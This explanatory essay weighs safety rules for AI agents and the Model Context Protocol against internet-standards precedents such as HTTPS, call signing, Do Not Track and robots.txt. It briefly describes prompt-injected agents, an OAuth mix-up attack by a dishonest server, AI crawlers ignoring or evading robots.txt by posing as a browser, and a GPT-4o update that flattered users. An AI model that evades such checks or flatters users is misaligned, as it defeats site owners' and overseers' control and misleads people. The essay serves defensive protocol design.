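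The payroll files are different because nobody can reverse a disclosure. Saltzer and Schroeder described systems that tried to control information after releasing it. One of these, ADEPT, labeled every output with the highest classification among its inputs, much as SEP-1913 proposes for agents. Saltzer and Schroeder called such systems rare and their mechanisms incomplete. The drive therefore has to block an unknown agent before the agent opens the salary spreadsheet.

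## What internet standards bodies learned about building in security

The owner of a drive who can't inspect the agents that call it faces a problem that long predates agents. Operators of email servers, websites and telephone networks have long had to deal with strangers' software. Engineers have tried several ways to build protection into the messages that programs exchange, with effects ranging from almost none to changes across most of the internet.

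Many of the engineers worked through the IETF, the body that maintains OAuth. It has no formal membership. Anyone can join a working group's mailing list, propose a text and argue over it, and the group looks for rough consensus instead of counting votes. A committee of experienced participants, the Internet Engineering Steering Group (IESG), approves the result, which the IETF then publishes as a numbered document called an RFC. (The letters stand for "Request for Comments", although by then the time for comments is usually over.)

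The IETF has no inspectors and can't fine anyone. Companies mostly follow its standards because their products stop working with everyone else's if they get the messages wrong. Breaking a safety rule often causes no such failure. For example, a host that skips a confirmation prompt gets its result sooner, without the error that a malformed `tools/call` message would immediately cause.

### A security analysis in every standard

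Every RFC has to discuss security, but these discussions had often been weak. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) set out what they must contain. Writers must list which attacks the protocol prevents, which it is open to, and which are out of scope and why. They must consider at least eavesdropping, denial of service, and several ways of tampering with messages, such as replaying an old one. They should also describe the risk that remains once every protection is in place.

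The IESG enforces this duty by withholding approval, and it generally refuses to approve a standard that doesn't provide for strong authentication, but its power ends once the standard is published. The guidelines also allow a protocol to remain vulnerable to some attacks, as long as its specification identifies them.

The duty to address security in a specification came too late for email. The original specification of SMTP, the protocol that carries email between servers, had no security section, and even fairly casual users could forge a sender's address. By 2003, a new rule couldn't easily fix this. Rescorla and Korver explain that a receiving server couldn't realistically reject unauthenticated senders, because most senders were unauthenticated and email would have stopped working.

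MCP could run into the same problem. Its first version had no authorization mechanism, and its maintainers added one four months later, in March 2025. Many remote servers still accept connections from anyone, and a host that refused to connect to them would deprive its users of many tools.

A thorough analysis also can't give a protocol information that its messages don't contain. Rescorla and Korver observe that spam looks like any other email at the protocol level, because the difference is almost entirely social. An advertisement from a shop where the recipient once bought something might be spam to one person but not to another. Similarly, a server can't determine from a request to delete `supplier_2017.pdf` whether the file should be deleted.

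The email specification offers a way to cope with rules that nobody can enforce. It recommends that servers not copy the full list of recipients into a message's headers, since that would expose anyone on blind copy. Because servers often didn't follow this recommendation, the specification also suggests that the sender transmit each blind copy separately, so that no receiving server has the other names to reveal. In the invoice job, the firm would do the same by giving the agent a token that doesn't grant access to the payroll folder, instead of relying on every host to tell its model not to look there.

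### Refusing to build in wiretaps

In 1999, engineers working on a standard for internet telephony asked whether it should include wiretapping functions, which many countries legally required of telephone companies. The IETF's leaders put the question to everyone. Nearly 500 people joined a mailing list to discuss it, and 29 spoke at a meeting in Washington. Few supported the idea strongly, many opposed it, and a sizable share declined to take a side.

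The IETF (2000) decided not to consider requirements for wiretapping in its standards, partly because laws differ between countries while the standards apply everywhere. Another reason was that a system that can be tapped must be able to pass a conversation to a third party without alerting the people talking, so it can never guarantee them privacy, even if nobody uses the function. The extra complexity also makes accidental flaws more likely.

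The IETF took no position on whether wiretapping is wrong, partly because there is "no means of detecting the morality of an act 'on the wire'". Similarly, a server can't tell from the traffic it receives whether a planted instruction prompted an agent's request.

The IETF could enforce its decision only through control over its own documents, and wiretapping continued. In 2004 the equipment maker Cisco published its own design for lawful interception, and the IETF's steering group added a note explaining why it regarded such designs as matters for individual vendors. Twenty years later, US agencies disclosed that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information that law enforcement had requested under court orders. The IETF had warned of something close to this, but its decision did nothing to prevent it.

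The same technical objection would apply to a hidden channel in MCP for inspecting agents, but much less to a check that the host or the drive performs openly.

### How the web became encrypted

The IETF took a firmer position after Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed the scale of government surveillance in 2013. *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (Farrell and Tschofenig, 2014) recorded its consensus that designers should make mass surveillance much more expensive, or infeasible where possible. The paper used "attack" in a technical sense, to mean anything done without the agreement of the people communicating that subverts their intent. The listener's motive doesn't matter, because a protocol that lets a well-meaning agency listen also lets a criminal listen.

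The new duty on designers was light. They needed a good answer if somebody asked how they had considered surveillance. Farrell and Tschofenig also acknowledged that the IETF doesn't control whether or how anyone deploys its standards.

The means of encrypting the web already existed. HTTPS, the encrypted form of the web's main protocol, works roughly as follows:

1. A website obtains a certificate, in which an organization that browsers trust confirms that a public key belongs to the site's domain name.
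2. When somebody visits, the site sends the certificate and proves that it holds the matching private key.
3. The browser checks both, and stops with a warning if either check fails.
4. The browser and the site agree on temporary keys and encrypt everything that follows.

For years most sites did not use HTTPS, because the certificates it requires cost money and were a nuisance to install. Let's Encrypt, a nonprofit that began issuing certificates in 2015, made them free and automated the installation.

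Browser makers pressured websites to encrypt their traffic. The 2015 standard for HTTP/2, a faster version of the web's protocol, left encryption optional, but the major browsers supported HTTP/2 only over encrypted connections, so sites had to encrypt to get the extra speed. Browser makers also withheld features such as access to a visitor's location from unencrypted pages. From July 2018, Google's Chrome labeled every unencrypted page "Not secure".

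By Google's measurements, the share of pages that Chrome loaded over HTTPS rose from 30–45 percent in 2015, depending on the operating system, to 95–99 percent around 2020. It is hard to say how much of this the IETF's 2014 decision caused, because free certificates, browser warnings and Google's preference for encrypted sites in search results all arrived within a few years of each other. But it is fairly clear that the shift happened because a handful of companies controlled the programs people used to reach websites, those programs could detect a missing certificate automatically, and the burden fell on the site's owner.

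Encryption protects the connection but doesn't identify who is at the other end beyond a domain name. A fraudster can get a certificate for a fraudulent site as easily as a bank can for its own. The signature on an A2A Agent Card has the same limit.

### Signed telephone calls

A scammer who calls the office worker can make her phone display her bank's number. STIR/SHAKEN, a set of standards for signing calls, is meant to expose this. An IETF working group wrote the underlying protocols (STIR), and two industry bodies specified how telephone companies should use them (SHAKEN). Unlike the other standards here, this one is compulsory under a US law, the TRACED Act of 2019. Trusty (2026) notes in *Statement of Commissioner Olivia Trusty* that telephone companies have been deploying the technology for roughly five years.

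The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telephone regulator, describes the procedure in the FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026). In outline, it has four steps:

1. The caller's provider chooses an attestation level. A means that it knows the customer and the customer's right to use the displayed number. B means that it knows the customer but can't confirm the right to the number. C means only that it put the call onto the network.
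2. The provider writes the number, the level and its own identity into a short record, and signs the record with its private key.
3. The record travels with the call through any providers in between.
4. The recipient's provider uses the matching public key to check the signature, and can take the result into account when it decides whether to block or label the call.

A provider needs a certificate to sign calls, and an industry body, STI-GA, sets the conditions for getting and losing one. STI-GA (2026) reports that many providers lost or gained authorization in 2025 because of FCC orders.

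Coverage is still patchy. The signatures work only on networks that use internet technology, and the law exempts some providers. TNS (2026), a company that sells call-screening services, found that the largest US carriers signed 85 percent of the traffic between them in 2025, compared with 17.5 percent for smaller carriers. TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026), based on data from hundreds of providers that use the company's software, reports that 54.8 percent of calls arrived with a signature, the highest share so far.

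TransNexus also reports how many calls at each level were robocalls, meaning automated calls, some of which are legitimate:

| Attestation level | Share of all calls received | Robocalls among them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 33.8% | 1.6% |
| B | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| C | 8.0% | 7.8% |

(The three shares add up to 47.5 percent. TransNexus doesn't explain why this is less than 54.8.)

The level does carry information, since a C call is about five times as likely to be a robocall as an A call. But there are so many A calls that they still make up a large part of the problem. If vᵢ is the share of calls at level i and rᵢ is the share of those that are robocalls, level A accounts for

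v_A r_A / (v_A r_A + v_B r_B + v_C r_C) = 0.0054 / 0.0138 ≈ 39%

of the robocalls in the table. Providers with the worst records use the top level freely. The ten signers with the highest proportion of robocalls gave an A to 71 percent of the calls they signed in August. A similar count that the FCC cites, for the ten providers that generated the most robocalls, came to 89.4 percent.

Cryptography can't prevent this, because the signature proves only which provider made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. The provider alone decides whether to write A or C, and it often has a commercial reason to carry the call. Numeracle, a company that verifies callers' identities, told the FCC that originating carriers are "compensated based on traffic volume, not traffic integrity". In another company's analysis, 25 carriers accounted for 80 percent of the illegal calls. In one case, other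 providers kept accepting a company's calls after repeated investigations had traced scams to it.

The total number of robocalls in the United States hasn't changed much. Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* cites estimates by YouMail, a call-blocking company, of 50 to 55 billion a year for the past five years. According to ConsumerAffairs' *US robocall volume reaches one year high in July* (2026), there were 48.7 billion in the 12 months to July 2026, the lowest 12-month total since September 2022. But monthly volume had risen by more than 15 percent since October 2025, and 2.13 billion of July's 4.35 billion calls were telemarketing or suspected scams.

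These totals are a harsh test of a standard meant to combat faked numbers, since a scammer can call from his own number. An FCC fact sheet, *Improving Verification and Presentation of Caller Identification Information* (2025), says the system can help reveal a faked number but doesn't tell people who is calling. In 2025, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2025), the FCC asked whether to judge the system by its effect on illegal calls as well as by how well it authenticates calls.

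The FCC is now trying to change the incentives. In May 2026 it proposed that providers investigate the companies whose calls they accept, and that they refuse unsigned calls on internet-based networks. In November it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to US phone numbers, as Phillips (2026) reports in *Fed up with robocalls?* Both measures depend more on who may take part than on what a signature proves.

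### Do Not Track

Do Not Track was a header, `DNT: 1`, that a browser added to each request to tell a website that the visitor didn't want companies to track her across sites. Firefox introduced it in 2011, and other browsers soon copied it. The World Wide Web Consortium, which maintains many of the web's standards, set up a group to define what a site had to do when it received the header.

Do Not Track worked only if sites and advertising companies honored the signal, and nothing required them to. They earned money from tracking, and users couldn't tell whether it had stopped. In 2012 Microsoft turned the signal on by default in a new version of Internet Explorer. Advertisers then argued that it no longer reflected a user's choice, and Yahoo announced that it would ignore the signal from that browser. In 2014 Yahoo stopped honoring it altogether. The W3C working group closed in January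 2019 for lack of adoption, and Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards, partly because the signal helped trackers tell browsers apart.

A field for user approval in MCP could go the same way if some hosts filled it in by default.

A later signal, Global Privacy Control, is technically almost identical, but California requires businesses that sell personal data to treat it as a valid request to stop. In 2022 the cosmetics chain Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had failed to honor the signal. Regulators can enforce the rule even though the signal itself doesn't prove compliance, because they can visit a website with the signal switched on and see what the site does.

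### robots.txt

Since 1994 website owners have used a file named `robots.txt` to ask crawlers, the programs that collect pages for search engines and other services, to stay out of parts of their sites. Martijn Koster, who ran a website himself, proposed it after crawlers had overwhelmed his server. According to *The case for the Robots Exclusion Protocol*, it served as an informal standard for over 20 years before the IETF adopted it in 2022. If the firm's drive were a public website, its file might read:

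```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /payroll/

User-agent: ExampleBot
Disallow: /
```

The asterisk addresses every crawler without rules of its own, and the second group excludes one crawler completely. Each crawler chooses its own name. Koster, Illyes and colleagues write in the standard, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, that crawlers "are requested to honor" the rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". In the IETF's earlier draft, *REP* (June 2022), crawlers were "expected to obey". Koster and colleagues also warn that the file is public, so listing a path reveals that it exists. The firm's file would therefore show anyone where to look for its salaries.

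Search engines mostly complied anyway, because they needed pages to show their users and a site owner could block a crawler that misbehaved. Site owners also gained from the arrangement, because search engines sent them visitors.

AI companies have weaker reasons to comply, because a chatbot that answers from a page may send the page's owner no visitors. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, reported that the share of AI bots' requests that ignored `robots.txt` rose from 3.3 percent in the last quarter of 2024 to about 13 percent in the second quarter of 2025. Its business depends on such findings, but academic researchers have also found noncompliance. In 2025, Kim and colleagues at Duke University changed the `robots.txt` rules on their institution's websites and watched 130 self-declared bots for 40 days. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules,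 and AI search crawlers rarely checked the file.

In August 2025 the network company Cloudflare reported that it had set up new websites that no search engine had listed, banned all bots from them in their robots.txt files, and asked AI services about their contents. Perplexity's service answered in detail. Cloudflare said that when it blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, requests arrived from a program that identified itself as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT's crawler read the robots.txt file and stopped. Perplexity disputed the findings and argued that fetching a page because a user has asked about it isn't crawling.

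That argument matters for agents. When the office worker asks her agent to read one web page, it's unclear whether the agent should follow rules written for crawlers or have the same access she would. The request doesn't settle this, and an agent can avoid the question by identifying itself as a browser.

### The evil bit

*The Security Flag in the IPv4 Header* (Bellovin, 2003), an April Fools' joke written in the form of an internet standard, proposed a way for firewalls to recognize attacks. Every packet of internet data has one unused bit in its header. Attackers would set this "evil bit" to 1, everyone else would leave it at 0, and firewalls would drop the packets marked 1. Under the proposal, attack programs "MUST" use the bit, and insecure systems that receive an evil packet may choose to crash. According to its security section, everything depends on the bit "being set properly".

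The joke has a serious point, which a little probability makes exact. Suppose a firewall receives a packet with the bit at 0. The odds that the packet is an attack, compared with the odds before anyone looked at the bit, change by the factor

P(bit = 0 | attack) / P(bit = 0 | harmless).

An attacker who wants to get through writes 0, and so does everyone else, so both probabilities are 1, the factor is also 1, and the label gives the firewall no information. A label like this is informative only if the people it is meant to catch are less likely than others to write the reassuring value, and they won't be unless lying is difficult or has a downside for them.

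"Evil bit" has become shorthand for simple technical fixes that need wrongdoers to cooperate, according to Wikipedia's article on the term. MCP's `readOnlyHint` has this flaw when the server is dishonest. An A-level attestation has it to a lesser degree, because a provider that misuses one has signed it and could lose its certificate.

### Cryptography, incentives or law

Internet security features do not divide neatly into those that succeed because software can check them cryptographically and those that fail because, like the "evil bit," they rely on attackers to label their own traffic as malicious.

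| Case | Can a program check it cryptographically? | Did those who had to act gain by complying? | Did the law require it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web encryption | Yes | Yes, once browsers penalized sites without it | For most sites, no | Nearly universal |
| STIR/SHAKEN | The signature, but not the attestation level | Often not | Yes | About half of calls signed, robocalls down slightly |
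| robots.txt and search engines | No | Yes | No | Mostly honored for decades |
| robots.txt and AI crawlers | No | Less | No | Uneven |
| Do Not Track | No | No | No | Abandoned |
| Global Privacy Control | No | Only by avoiding penalties | In California and some other states | Penalties for companies that ignored it |

Search engines honored `robots.txt` even though it used no cryptography. Legal mandates got STIR/SHAKEN call signing adopted much faster than it would have spread by itself, but providers could technically comply while signing whatever their customers sent, and scam calls still arrive with valid signatures. The web became encrypted largely without a legal mandate.

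Incentives fit the results best, but this is weak evidence. Companies usually do what is profitable, and half a dozen cases chosen because they are well known can't separate three causes that tend to occur together. The cases do suggest how someone can create an incentive where none existed. Browser makers could penalize unencrypted sites because their software could detect them instantly and automatically on every visit. Cryptography mattered there because it made the penalty easy to apply. Nobody could see violations of Do Not Track, so nobody could penalize them. Global Privacy Control still depends on investigators testing sites, which is slower but much better than nothing.

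Who did the checking also mattered. A browser checks a certificate on behalf of the person whose data would leak, whereas in STIR/SHAKEN the provider that vouches for a caller is usually paid by that caller.

By this standard, token checks on the firm's drive have good prospects. The drive can verify a token automatically, and its owner suffers if the drive admits the wrong program. The makers of the most popular hosts could add pressure, as browser makers did, for example by warning users about remote servers that don't require a token and later refusing to connect to them. A few such companies acting together might achieve more than changing OPTIONAL to MUST in the specification. Confirmation prompts have worse prospects, because a server can't detect whether one appeared and a host that shows fewer prompts is more pleasant to use.

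### Where agents differ

Rescorla and Korver state that internet security generally assumes the programs at both ends of a connection are sound and the attacker controls the network between them. Everything described so far rests on that assumption, as do encryption, signatures and certificates. Rescorla and Korver call protection against a compromised end "extraordinarily difficult".

The usual danger for an agent is that one end of the connection is compromised, which a planted instruction can do without anyone breaking into a computer. Even perfect encryption would not then stop the agent from sending stolen files to the attacker's address.

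Web encryption also had an advantage over most rules for agents because it barely inconveniences users. Once a site has a certificate, the browser never has to know what a page is for, and visitors notice no difference, so the site loses none of them. Narrow scopes and prompts both take up users' time, and host makers who imposed them would risk losing customers to a more permissive competitor.

Rescorla and Korver say that when an endpoint is compromised, designers can still aim to limit the damage, as a narrow scope does. But none of the precedents shows how to protect the contract, because the agent that deletes it is neither forged nor dishonest.

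## How protocols become hard to change

A protocol becomes harder to change as more software depends on it, a process engineers call ossification. For example, MCP's maintainers could make authorization mandatory in their next revision, but servers already running without it would keep admitting anyone until somebody updated them. Ossification can prevent maintainers from adding a good safety rule or removing a bad one.

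### Why unused features stop working

Designers usually leave room in a protocol for later additions, such as a version number or a list of optional features. These extension points often fail when somebody finally uses them. Thomson and Pauly (2021), in *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms*, explain why in a document for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's design. The process goes roughly like this:

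1. The first developers want their programs to work with everyone else's. Nothing uses the extension points yet, so the developers barely test them.
2. Some programs have bugs there. They crash or hang up when they receive an unfamiliar value, but nobody sends one, so nobody notices.
3. The programs spread. So do middleboxes, machines such as firewalls that sit between the two ends and read what passes, and these can have the same bugs.
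4. Years later, a company adds a new feature. Some of its connections fail, and customers blame the new product because the old one still works.
5. Other companies see this and wait. The extension point stays unused, and the faulty programs stay in place.

A low failure rate is enough to put companies off. If a share f of servers rejects the new feature and a customer uses n servers, chosen at random, the chance that she runs into at least one failure is

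1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f at 2 percent and n at 50, that is 64 percent. A rival product without the feature works with all 50 servers.

Thomson and Pauly argue that constant use mostly prevents this, while careful design doesn't. For example, an email program has to read a message's header fields to deliver it. New kinds of field keep appearing, so every email program has to handle fields it doesn't recognize, which it does by ignoring them.

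Email is easy to extend because email software ignores what it doesn't recognize, but that's a bad way to treat a safety rule. Suppose the office worker's agent sends the drive a deletion request with a new field that means "only if nobody has opened this file for a year". An old server that ignores unknown fields will delete the file even if someone opened it recently. AP2, the payments protocol, instead requires merchants to treat any limit they don't recognize as failed. That is safer, but merchants then refuse purchases that use a new kind of limit until they update their software, and whoever uses the limit first loses the most sales.

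### TLS 1.3

TLS is the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. Up to version 1.2, the client stated the highest version it supported, and the server was supposed to answer with the highest version they had in common. Some servers that did not support version 1.3 closed the connection instead when a client offered it. Scans in about 2016 found this fault in a low single-digit percentage of web servers. The designers of TLS 1.3 therefore stopped using the version field to negotiate. A client that supports 1.3 still writes "1.2" in that field and lists the versions it supports in an extension.

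Middleboxes were a separate problem. When Google switched on TLS 1.3 in Chrome in February 2017, a school district in Maryland found that thousands of its Chromebooks couldn't connect through its web filter, and Google switched it off again. Google, Mozilla and Facebook then tried several variants on real connections and compared the failure rates with those of TLS 1.2. The variant that worked looks like a TLS 1.2 connection picking up where an earlier one left off:

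- The client sends a session number that TLS 1.3 doesn't need.
- The server repeats the number and gives its own version as 1.2.
- Both sides send a message that used to announce a switch to encryption and now does nothing.

With this disguise, TLS 1.3 connections failed about as often as TLS 1.2 connections. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in August 2018, ten years after TLS 1.2. Much of the equipment that had blocked connections was installed for security, but it rejected the more secure protocol because the messages looked unfamiliar.

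### Greasing and the DNS flag day

David Benjamin, an engineer at Google, devised GREASE, a way to keep extension points from "rusting" shut. The standard reserves a set of meaningless values, and a client adds one at random to the options it offers. A correct server ignores the value, but a faulty one fails immediately, ideally while its developer is still testing it and can easily fix the bug.

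Greasing has revealed real faults in TLS software, but Thomson and Pauly call it superficial. Greasing shows that a server tolerates a meaningless option, which is only a small part of supporting a real one. It also doesn't suit every kind of extension point. For example, it can't protect the old TLS version field. And it needs enough companies to accept some failed connections for everyone's benefit.

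Repairing an extension point that has already failed takes much more effort. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into numerical addresses. Its newer features, including the signatures that protect answers against forgery, need an extension called EDNS, which dates from 1999. Some DNS servers didn't respond properly to queries that used EDNS, so the programs that look up names began retrying without it. The retries kept sites reachable, but they gave the owners of faulty servers no reason to fix them, and every lookup that succeeded on a retry went without EDNS.

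On 1 February 2019, the "DNS flag day", the makers of the main DNS lookup programs and several large public DNS services removed this workaround together. Because they acted at the same time, users couldn't escape the failures by switching to a competitor. Thomson and Pauly report that the change took enormous coordination, and that a small number of servers and the domain names they served became unreachable for most people. They think the change was possible partly because most servers already supported EDNS.

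### MCP's authorization rules since 2024

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is only two years old, and its maintainers have changed it often so far. The table draws on the changelogs they publish with each revision.

| Revision | Days since the last one | Change to authorization |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 November 2024 | – | No authorization rules |
| 26 March 2025 | 141 | First rules, using OAuth 2.1 |
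| 18 June 2025 | 84 | MCP servers become OAuth resource servers, and clients MUST name the server a token is for |
| 25 November 2025 | 160 | A web address becomes a recommended form of client ID, and servers can request more scopes as work goes on |
| 28 July 2026 | 245 | Dynamic client registration is deprecated, and clients MUST check the `iss` field if a response contains one |

Anyone who built a server to the March 2025 rules had 84 days before the next set arrived.

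The July 2026 rule about `iss` is only half in force. In this field, an authorization server identifies itself when it sends a client a one-time code. The field prevents a mix-up attack. Suppose that the free PDF converter is dishonest and runs its own authorization server:

1. The worker connects her agent to the converter. The client records that it is dealing with the converter's authorization server.
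2. That server redirects her browser to the firm's authorization server, with a request for access to the drive that appears to come from her client.
3. She approves, and the firm's authorization server returns a code to the client.
4. The client thinks that the code came from the converter's server. It sends the code there, along with the secret that proves it started the request.
5. The converter exchanges both for a token that opens the drive.

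If the response in step 3 names the firm's server, the client stops because that server doesn't match the one it recorded. Lauber (2026) explains in *Recommend Issuer (iss) Parameter in MCP Auth Responses* that not every authorization server sends the `iss` field. Clients therefore MUST check it when it is present, but authorization servers only SHOULD include it.

The strict half of the rule doesn't help much without the lenient half. If the firm's server leaves out `iss`, the client has nothing to compare. The client should still reject the response if the server it recorded had advertised that it would send the field, but the recorded server is the converter's, which is unlikely to advertise that. Model Context Protocol therefore specifies that the client should proceed.

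The maintainers expect a future revision to change the SHOULD to a MUST. Once clients reject every response without `iss`, the attack will no longer work, but logins through authorization servers that haven't been updated will also fail. This would be a small flag day, and the maintainers have left the details to that revision.

Another recommendation became a requirement in July with much less trouble. A server may now ask the user a question only while handling a request from the user's client. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced this in May, together with a new message format in which a server asks questions by replying to a request. A server that follows the format therefore cannot send a question unprompted.

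### How far implementers have fallen behind

There seems to be no published count of MCP servers by revision, and the maintainers acknowledge that they have no shared data on which features people use. Even finding the servers is hard, because nobody keeps a complete list. *Exposed by Design* had to combine eleven kinds of source, such as package registries and internet scans, to confirm 640 servers.

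The limited evidence available suggests that implementations lag behind protocol revisions. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025) examined 341 clients and found that many still supported HTTP+SSE, a method of connecting to remote servers that the March 2025 revision had replaced about six months earlier. The study treats this as a sign that clients haven't kept up, though a client might also keep the old method to reach old servers. WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, wrote this autumn, without giving figures, that developers still widely omit two requirements from June 2025: the `resource` parameter and the server's check that a token is meant for it.

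Zhou and colleagues suggest that rapid changes to the rules may partly explain why servers comply so unevenly. They didn't test this, and OAuth is easy to implement incorrectly even when the specification doesn't change.

Large companies keep up with protocol changes. All four of the main official software kits supported the July revision on the day it came out. The Agentic AI Foundation's *The Ecosystem Responds to Stateless MCP* reports that cloud platforms and tool vendors shipped working versions within days. The foundation hosts MCP and has a strong incentive to advertise this, but the announcements are easy to check. I worry more about an unknown developer who published a drive connector in 2025 and has since lost interest in it.

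### Fixing a rule too early, or changing it too often

Suppose the first version of MCP had required a person to approve every tool call, which would have seemed prudent in 2024. Hosts that now use a classifier to review actions would be breaking the rule, even though Anthropic's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than its human testers did. The maintainers could change the rule, but any server or company policy that relied on it would have to change too. MCP instead used a weak SHOULD, which left hosts room to find out what worked.

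Dynamic client registration is an example. The March 2025 revision recommended it, and nearly all the servers that Zhou and colleagues tested had a flaw in it. It is now deprecated, meaning it still works but new software shouldn't adopt it. According to Model Context Protocol's (2026) registry of deprecated features, the earliest revision that can remove it is the first one released on or after 28 July 2027, by which time it will have lasted at least 28 months.

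Changing a protocol quickly causes different problems. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) added batching, which let a client send several requests in one message, in March 2025 and removed it in the next revision (Model Context Protocol, 2025). In July 2026 they removed sessions and the opening handshake, with no period in which both designs were valid. Stacklok's *Enterprise Readiness Guide for the July 2026 MCP* (2026) warns that a client that supports only the new version can't automatically use a server that supports only the old one. One of them has to support both versions, or an intermediary has to translate.

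Removing a feature can also remove a protection that developers had built on it. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* gives an example. Servers used to recognize a continuing job by a session number, and the maintainers had told developers to tie that number to the logged-in user so that an attacker couldn't take over the job by guessing the number. Servers that need to keep information between requests now issue their own identifiers, such as a shopping cart number, and pass them back and forth as ordinary tool arguments. The old advice still applies to these identifiers, but a cart number doesn't look like it needs protecting.

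In the other case, official documentation for two software kits had shown developers how to reuse an identifier from MCP's elicitation messages as a defense against forged logins. The July revision dropped the identifier, so each server now has to create its own. Descope sells identity software, so it benefits if this sounds difficult. Still, the maintainers made these changes mainly so servers would be easier to run at scale, and a developer could easily overlook their effect on security.

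### Deprecation and extensions

The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol say they don't intend breaking changes to be the norm. Their new deprecation policy, set out in proposal SEP-2596, puts every feature in one of three states: active, deprecated or removed. A deprecated feature must stay for at least twelve months after the release of the revision that deprecates it. The maintainers may then remove it, but don't have to. The official software kits must mark the feature as deprecated and should warn developers whose programs use it.

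The maintainers can shorten the wait to 90 days if removing a feature is the only way to fix an active security risk it poses. Dynamic client registration probably wouldn't qualify, because server owners can fix most of the flaws researchers have found.

The policy is a compromise between the two dangers, and the proposal describes its gaps. A developer who rarely updates a software kit could go from a version released before the deprecation to one released after the removal, and never see the warning. Developers who don't use an official kit may get no warning, because MCP's messages have no field for one. The removal dates can also be unclear. The policy allows the maintainers to remove HTTP+SSE after a three-month grace period, while the release announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) promises "a year-long offramp".

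The policy also covers removing features, but it sets no notice period for turning a recommendation into a requirement. That change can break old software just as thoroughly as a removal, as the plan for `iss` shows.

New features can now start as extensions, which let people try a rule before it applies to everyone. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Extensions* describes three stages. An experimental extension can change at any time. A beta extension should change less, and its maintainers collect feedback from people who have implemented it. To become stable, an extension needs an automated test and a client and server that were built independently and work together. The maintainers can also promote an extension into the core protocol.

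A safety rule could go through these stages too. One authorization extension already lets a firm's administrators decide centrally which MCP servers employees' agents may use, so employees no longer have to approve each connection.

But extensions are always off until a developer turns them on. If one side lacks an extension, the other can fall back to the core protocol or refuse the request. For a safety rule, falling back repeats the mistake that DNS programs made with EDNS, and it lets an agent avoid the rule by not declaring support for the extension. If the firm wants proof of approval before any deletion, the drive has to refuse clients that can't supply it.

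Thomson and Pauly would probably approve of the design's single shared field, where clients and servers list all the extensions they support. Popular extensions, such as one that displays interactive pages inside a chat, will keep that field in use, so software should still tolerate the field when it lists a rarer safety extension. Hosts could also grease the field by adding made-up extension names.

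Gateways that filter agents' calls are a bigger worry. A cautious firm will set its gateway to allow only known kinds of message, as Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to refuse by default implies. The gateway will then block any new kind of safety message until somebody updates its list. Thomson and Pauly leave such deliberate blocking out of their analysis, and greasing doesn't help against it. TLS 1.3 dealt with middleboxes by encrypting more of the opening exchange, but MCP relies on gateways for enforcement, so its messages can't be hidden from them.

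### How model updates differ

A company that runs a model on its own machines can change the model's behavior for every user at once, without waiting for anyone to update a host or server. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI restored the previous version within days. By contrast, MCP's fastest route for removing a dangerous feature takes 90 days, and old servers may keep the feature even after that.

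But the update had also reached everyone before OpenAI understood its effects. Each revision of MCP comes with a list of changes. Developers can publish test results for a new version of a model, but nobody can list every disposition that training has altered. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked GPT-4 whether each of 500 numbers was prime, and found that its accuracy fell from 97.6 percent in March to 2.4 percent in June. Critics pointed out that all the numbers were prime, so the model may simply have switched its usual answer from "yes" to "no". Even that kind of shift would be worrying in an agent, which might stop asking before it deletes an unfamiliar file while its scores on most tests stayed the same.

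Many developers offer dated versions of their models that don't change until the developer retires them. A firm that stays on one avoids unexpected changes in behavior but misses improvements, such as better resistance to planted instructions. A downloaded model can stay in use for as long as anyone wants to run it, with the constraints it had when it was downloaded.

Old models are also harder to exclude than old protocol software. Every MCP request now includes the protocol revision it follows, so a server can reject clients that use an outdated one. A client gains little by misreporting its revision, because its messages have to match the format of the revision it claims. A server has no similar way to check which model wrote a request or when that model's training ended.

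For the invoice job, the firm would do best to stay on a dated version of the model and repeat its test with the misfiled contracts before each switch to a new version. It needn't repeat the test for the payroll folder if the agent's token doesn't cover that folder, because the drive will block the new model as it did the old one.

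## Who writes the rules

Eight people will decide whether MCP ever requires a host to ask before it deletes a file, and two of them can overrule the other six. A single company writes the rules trained into the office worker's model, and her firm has no vote on those rules or on MCP's.

### How a rule gets into MCP

Suppose the developer of a small drive connector wants MCP to require a person's approval before a host calls any tool marked destructive. Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced a formal route for such changes in July 2025, modeled partly on those of the programming languages Python and Rust. Under the current rules, her idea would go through roughly these steps:

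1. She writes an SEP, MCP's form of proposal, and posts it publicly. Anyone may do this.
2. She finds a maintainer to sponsor it. The lead of the relevant working group can close a proposal that doesn't fit the roadmap, but has to record the reason, and she can appeal to the Core Maintainers.
3. The Core Maintainers, who meet every two weeks, discuss the proposal and vote.
4. The Lead Maintainers can veto the result. The rules expect them to explain their reasoning in public.
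5. If the proposal survives, a later revision contains the new rule, and the makers of hosts decide whether to follow it.

The second step is probably the hardest. Paul Carleton, a Core Maintainer, told an IETF meeting in June that the project publishes a list of priorities and puts no effort into SEPs outside it. That is a sensible way to use scarce reviewers, but whoever writes the list decides a lot before anyone votes.

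She could also take her idea to the advisory Tool Annotations group, but large companies like those in the group often build both hosts and servers. Microsoft, for example, makes VS Code, which is a host, and owns GitHub, which runs an MCP server. Such a company knows how much work a new rule would create for both. It also has reason to resist her idea, because its host would show more prompts and its server's developers would have to label their tools correctly. Small developers can join the discussion too, but only in their own time.

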